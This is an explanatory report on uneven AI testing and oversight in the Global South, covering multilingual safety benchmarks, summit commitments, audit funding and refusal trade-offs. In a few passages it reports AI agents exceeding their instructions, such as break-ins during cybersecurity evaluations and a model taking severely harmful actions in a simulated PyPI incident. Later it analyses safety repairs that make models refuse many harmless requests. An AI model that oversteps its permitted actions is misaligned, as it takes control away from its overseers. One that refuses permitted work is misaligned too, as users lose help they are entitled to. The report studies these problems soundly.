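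The evidence so far suggests that failures involving agents that exceed their instructions surface first in the laboratories. There are good reasons to expect wrong advice and poor scoring targets to do more harm where safeguards are weak, but little reason to expect the first reports to come from there. The chatbot lawsuits fit neither prediction well, because the users were members of the public in a rich country with active courts.

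### What would decide between them

Counting news stories or lawsuits can't settle the disagreement, because the count depends on both how often failures happen and how likely they are to be reported. A fair comparison requires people to look equally hard for failures in both places.

If fluent readers checked random samples of the same product's medical answers in Hausa and English and found many more serious errors in Hausa, that would support the view that failures happen first where safeguards are weakest. If clinics or charities repeatedly reported new kinds of failure before developers saw them in their own tests, that would support the stronger claim that failures also surface there first.

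The laboratory view would gain support if new kinds of failure kept appearing first in developers' records, even after outside firms and public agencies had searched their own logs just as thoroughly. It would also gain support if longer tasks and broader permissions raised failure rates much more than differences in the user's country or language did. It would lose support if the same agents, with the same permissions, exceeded their instructions more often in lightly supervised offices in poorer countries.

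Investigators would need to record when each failure first happened as well as when someone reported it. With only the report date, the Opus 4.6 incident would look like a problem from August instead of January.

### Whether an early failure warns anyone else

An early report helps people elsewhere if their systems can fail for the same reason and someone acts on the warning. This worked fairly well among the laboratories. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other developers to review their tests, and Meta disclosed its incident a week later. But if Google or Irregular recognised the May break-ins at the time, they could have warned other developers sooner, which might have prevented some of the later ones.

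Faults that come from training can reach every customer who uses the model. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of working around the obstacle. It released a version trained without them, partly because its employees found that version much more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake. In a simulated repeat of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

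Faults specific to a language or a local product don't carry over like this. An American lawsuit could lead OpenAI to improve how ChatGPT responds to distressed teenagers in English, but corrections made in English often don't extend to Hindi or Tamil. A Kenyan lender may check its assumptions after learning about Robodebt and still not know which ones are wrong.

A successful fix can be misleading. Suppose that in the invented example, a quarter of B's failures have the same cause as A's, and the rest come from the chatbot's poor Hausa. The developer learns of the shared fault from A's early reports and fixes it completely. A's 1,000 monthly failures disappear, but B's fall only from 400 to 300.

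Total reports then fall from 10.2 a month to 0.15, a drop of more than 98%. A developer that judged the fix by complaints would think it had almost solved the problem, although B's users would still have three-quarters of the failures they had before. The average wait for the next report from B would also grow, to nearly seven months.

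## What would even out testing and oversight?

A developer that waits for complaints will hear little about faults that appear only in Hausa. Someone has to look for them, which takes money, Hausa speakers and access to the system. In 2026, AI companies, UN staff, auditors and research institutes proposed plans to provide some of these resources.

### What AI companies promised in New Delhi

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of global AI summits and the first in the Global South. Leading developers at the summit signed two voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregate figures on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings.

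Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues count thirteen signatories in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026). The Asia Group, a consultancy, names eleven in its briefing *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. None of the eleven is Chinese, although Chinese developers publish many of the open-weight models that local firms can adapt.

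The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and The Asia Group says the usage figures are due by then. The group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process. The promise of usage figures may not change much, since Anthropic was already publishing an index of Claude use in 2025.

The promise on languages addresses a bigger gap but is looser. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that signatories can choose their own tools and evaluation methods. The companies also pay for their own tests, so a company could translate an English multiple-choice exam into Hausa, run it once and say it had kept the promise.

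Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitments an essential first step but worry that they will become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results and to stop threatening independent researchers with legal action. Some companies already give researchers special access, but this lets the companies choose who evaluates them.

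They also want tests to match the actual service. If a chatbot gives advice on reproductive health in Tagalog, testers should ask what people in the Philippines would ask, including questions about subjects that carry stigma there. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, have shown that this can be done. They built a set of tests called Samiksha with Indian community health workers, who explained which words people use for health problems and how long an answer they want.

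### Which languages come first

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover ten to twenty of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, suggested dividing languages into three tiers. High-priority languages would get full testing, a second group would get basic testing, and the remaining low-resource languages would get a minimum "safety floor" and some research money.

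The Forum's brief is only a suggestion. It covers only hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it doesn't assign languages to tiers or define the floor. Developers would presumably pay for most of the work, but they would need more than money to find testers. Testing whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon requires a person who knows biology and is fluent in the language being tested.

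The Forum would prioritize languages partly by number of speakers and partly by where dangerous groups operate. A language could therefore get higher priority because attackers use it, but the scheme doesn't cover a vegetable seller's question about her daughter's fever. The Forum also wants results for each language instead of a single overall score, which would help her more if developers applied it to ordinary health questions.

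Safety tests in many languages aren't yet very informative, because a model can look safe simply by failing to understand the requests, as Qwen3 did in Yoruba. Song and colleagues, who work at South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), write that most low-resource languages can't yet be systematically tested for safety. They propose working in phases. A model must first recognise the script and understand the language, then follow instructions, then reason in context and handle uncertainty. Full alignment and monitoring come last.

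They also want measurable thresholds for what counts as supporting a language. Suppose a model had to understand 80% of requests before safety testing could begin. In the Nigerian study, only Gemini 2.0 Flash would have qualified in Yoruba. In Pidgin, Qwen3 would have qualified too, at 87%, although it gave harmful answers to 28% of the harmful requests.

UNDP supports some of the groundwork through its Local Language Accelerators, in countries including Mexico, Namibia and Serbia, where speakers help decide who owns the data and how to share any revenue. But anyone can already type a question in Lingala into a chatbot and get an answer, whatever phase the model has reached. A notice in Lingala that the developer hasn't tested the language would cost very little, though a person would have to write it.

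### Making evaluation a condition of funding

Better language tests don't help a child whom a government model scores wrongly. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want to oversee such systems through the institutions that fund them. They estimate that funders put 350 to 600 million dollars a year into AI for development, most of it from about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of these makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding.

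One proposal is that every grant or loan for an AI system should require an evaluation, paid for from the system's own budget and more demanding where the system has more power over people. The contract would set the terms of publication before there were any findings to suppress. Funders would also pay for open tests that don't depend on a single vendor.

The sums look manageable. Five per cent of the funding would be 17.5 to 30 million dollars a year, enough for 350 to 600 evaluations a year if each cost 50,000 dollars. That price is invented, since Galdon Clavell and Magaard give none.

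By July 2026, funders had shown little sign of requiring AI evaluation. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, which sets conditions for its lending, doesn't mention AI. As far as Galdon Clavell and Magaard know, neither Current AI, a public-interest fund launched in 2025 with $400 million, nor Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that pledged $500 million, requires evaluation. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility, mainly in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome its ambition but fear that many services will come to depend on one company's model and benchmarks.

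Supporters of mandatory audits mainly argue that more people will train as auditors once there is funded demand for them, and that few do now because hardly anyone has to hire one. They point to American securities law, which created much of the modern financial audit industry in the 1930s, and to the Equator Principles, under which banks have required environmental and social assessments from borrowers since 2003.

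They also cite medicine, where journal editors made registration of trials a condition of publication in 2005 and registrations tripled within two years, which supports their case. They add that the share of large, publicly funded heart trials with positive results fell from 57% to 8% after registration became mandatory. That fall can't be an effect of the editors' rule, because the underlying study, by Kaplan and Irvin, compared trials published before and after 2000.

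The best evidence that evaluation is feasible comes from Eticas's thirteen light assessments with the German development agency GIZ. Most of the systems were at an early stage, when changes are easy to make. Eticas advised a Ugandan team that estimates coffee yields from photographs to balance men and women in its training data and to anonymise farmers' records before releasing them. For Rwanda's landslide warnings, it recommended adding population and construction data so that the risk maps reflect changes in where people live.

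Thirteen assessments between 2022 and 2026 is about three a year. At that pace, assessing the 234 known public algorithms in Latin America would take more than seventy years. A shortage of money could explain the pace, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard would expect. But the teams had a sponsor who wanted the assessments, and they worked on subjects such as crops, forests and public information. A ministry that already scores children or benefit claimants has more to lose from an audit.

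### Is money what is missing?

Some of the evaluations described earlier ran into obstacles other than money.

| Case | What got in the way | Would a funder's condition have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare records in Telangana | Amnesty couldn't get access | Only if an outside funder had leverage over the system |
| Face recognition in Buenos Aires | Examiners needed a court order | Only if it covered the logs of live use |
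| Child-welfare scores in South America | The institutions never released the report | Yes, with a duty to publish |
| The thirteen light assessments | Teams had little reward for fixing problems | Yes, if later payments depended on the fixes |

Amnesty had money and staff but couldn't get access to the Telangana system. A funder's backing got the auditors access to the child-welfare records, but it didn't get their report published. A funder's contract can therefore substitute for a legal power, but only if the funder pays for the system and enforces the contract.

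Auditing skills are scarce in rich countries as well. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a survey of people who describe themselves as working in algorithm auditing, in which only 37% had ever taken part in an audit. Steady demand would probably fix the shortage over several years, though it would take longer in languages with few trained specialists.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the hardest constraint they meet is institutional. A landslide warning does little good if nobody can carry it to the village and get people out. Paying for more audits could therefore produce good advice that understaffed ministries can't follow. This doesn't refute their claim about auditors, because being able to evaluate a system is different from being able to act on the result.

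The proposal works best for public services backed by donors or development banks. It doesn't cover ChatGPT, and it generally covers Kenya's digital lenders only if a development funder has invested in them. A regulator would have to require evaluations of ChatGPT and the remaining lenders. Governments can also demand tests and incident reports when they buy a system with their own money, and they don't need a new AI law to do so.

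### Who would do the testing?

Research organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab and IIT Madras in India and ITS Rio in Brazil. According to Digital Watch, the network planned five projects for its first year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for government purchasing, better evaluation methods, and tests of whether language models help clinicians.

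Local researchers can find problems that a distant developer wouldn't think to test for. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at the launch. In some local languages, the phrase for a woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a system could translate every word correctly and still miss a medical emergency.

Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, but Masakhane, a well-known African language research community, works on only about 50. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several similar networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. Microsoft promised infrastructure and data to the new network, which will help, but the researchers will partly depend on a company whose products they may want to criticise. The network also can't make a lender or a ministry open its records.

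National AI safety institutes have government backing, and some can test models before release. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the institutes don't examine systems already in use. The institutes have an average budget of 10 million dollars and a few dozen staff each, and they focus on the dangers of frontier models. Singh and colleagues describe a further shift, with such institutes now testing for national security risks more than for bias. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States reorganised its own four months later.

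The charge is mostly fair, with one qualification. The joint test led by Singapore examined two models that anyone could already download, but without the instructions, documents and patients that a clinic's chatbot has. (Galdon Clavell and Magaard also blame the institutes' network for the narrow focus of the International AI Safety Report, which in fact came out of the summit process that began at Bletchley Park in 2023.)

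An AI safety institute with a few dozen staff couldn't inspect every clinic and lender in a large country. It could more usefully share its testing methods with the health ministry or the central bank, which already have power over these organisations. That wouldn't cover countries without an institute, and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab expects many countries in the Global South to go without one in the near term.

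### Who writes the tests?

In September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council that efforts to pace frontier AI must not become "a new form of gatekeeping", according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He argued that if a few countries set the pace and restrict the rest, a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion. Dar was speaking about slowing the most advanced AI, not about testing chatbots in Urdu, and he called for guardrails and regulation in the same speech.

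His worry does apply to testing, because whoever writes a compulsory test helps decide who may sell. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, almost all the bodies that accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, are in the Global North. If buyers required that certificate, a Kenyan startup might have to pay a British firm for it. The certificate would cover the startup's paperwork but wouldn't show whether its product works in Swahili.

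The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, came closer to this point at the same session. She said developing countries should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to create, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). But governments in the South don't agree on how much testing they want. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Nigeria's vice president: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The same week, 22 leaders backed an appeal from Finland and Norway for independent evaluation and testing before release.

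The Eticas proposal is open to the same objection, since a funder in Washington or Berlin would set terms for a ministry in Kampala. Galdon Clavell is president of an international auditors' association whose founding leaders all come from North America and Europe. She and Magaard acknowledge this danger and say that evaluation capacity must be built and held in the regions where the systems run. A funder's contracts could require a local institution to lead each evaluation. Work would be slower for the first few years because there are few such institutions to hire.

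Objections about sovereignty can also protect institutions from scrutiny by the people their models affect. The institutions that withheld the child-welfare audit kept it from foreigners and also from the families whose children the model scores.

### What testing costs a small developer

A fixed testing requirement takes a larger share of a small project's budget. If an evaluation cost a hypothetical 50,000 dollars, it would take a quarter of a charity's 200,000-dollar grant but only half a per cent of a 10-million-dollar programme. If the charity gives up its project, farmers may end up asking a general chatbot that nobody has tested on their crops.

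It makes sense to match the evaluation to what the system decides. A tool that searches policy documents might need only a light assessment, while one that ranks families for investigation should get a full audit whoever built it. Small developers shouldn't be exempt, because a small team can build a system with great power over people. The developers of the South American child-welfare model worked with a university centre, and the model scores millions of children.

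Shared materials would make testing less expensive for everyone. GIZ and Eticas published their assessment guide, so the next team doesn't have to write its questions from scratch. A working group at the New Delhi summit proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. Someone would have to keep paying to update it, because a test set loses its value once its questions appear in training data.

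### When stricter means less useful

Testing rules could also lead developers to make their models refuse too much. If a regulator counts only unsafe answers, the easiest way for a developer to improve a model's score in Sinhala is to make it refuse more requests of every kind.

The repair that Aziz and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5 raised refusals of harmful requests in Sinhala by about 33 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 14. If 100 out of every 100,000 requests were harmful, the repaired model would refuse about 33 more harmful requests and nearly 14,000 more harmless ones, or about 420 harmless ones for each harmful one. Real questions may be easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in the test, so the actual ratio could be lower.

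The same repair worked much better on Gemma 2. Averaged over six low-resource languages, the repaired model would refuse about 20 more harmful requests and 1,200 more harmless ones. A regulator that saw only the results for harmful requests would prefer the repaired Qwen, because it improved more on them. A regulator that required both figures in every language could accept the repair for Gemma and require Qwen's developers to improve their model's results in Sinhala.
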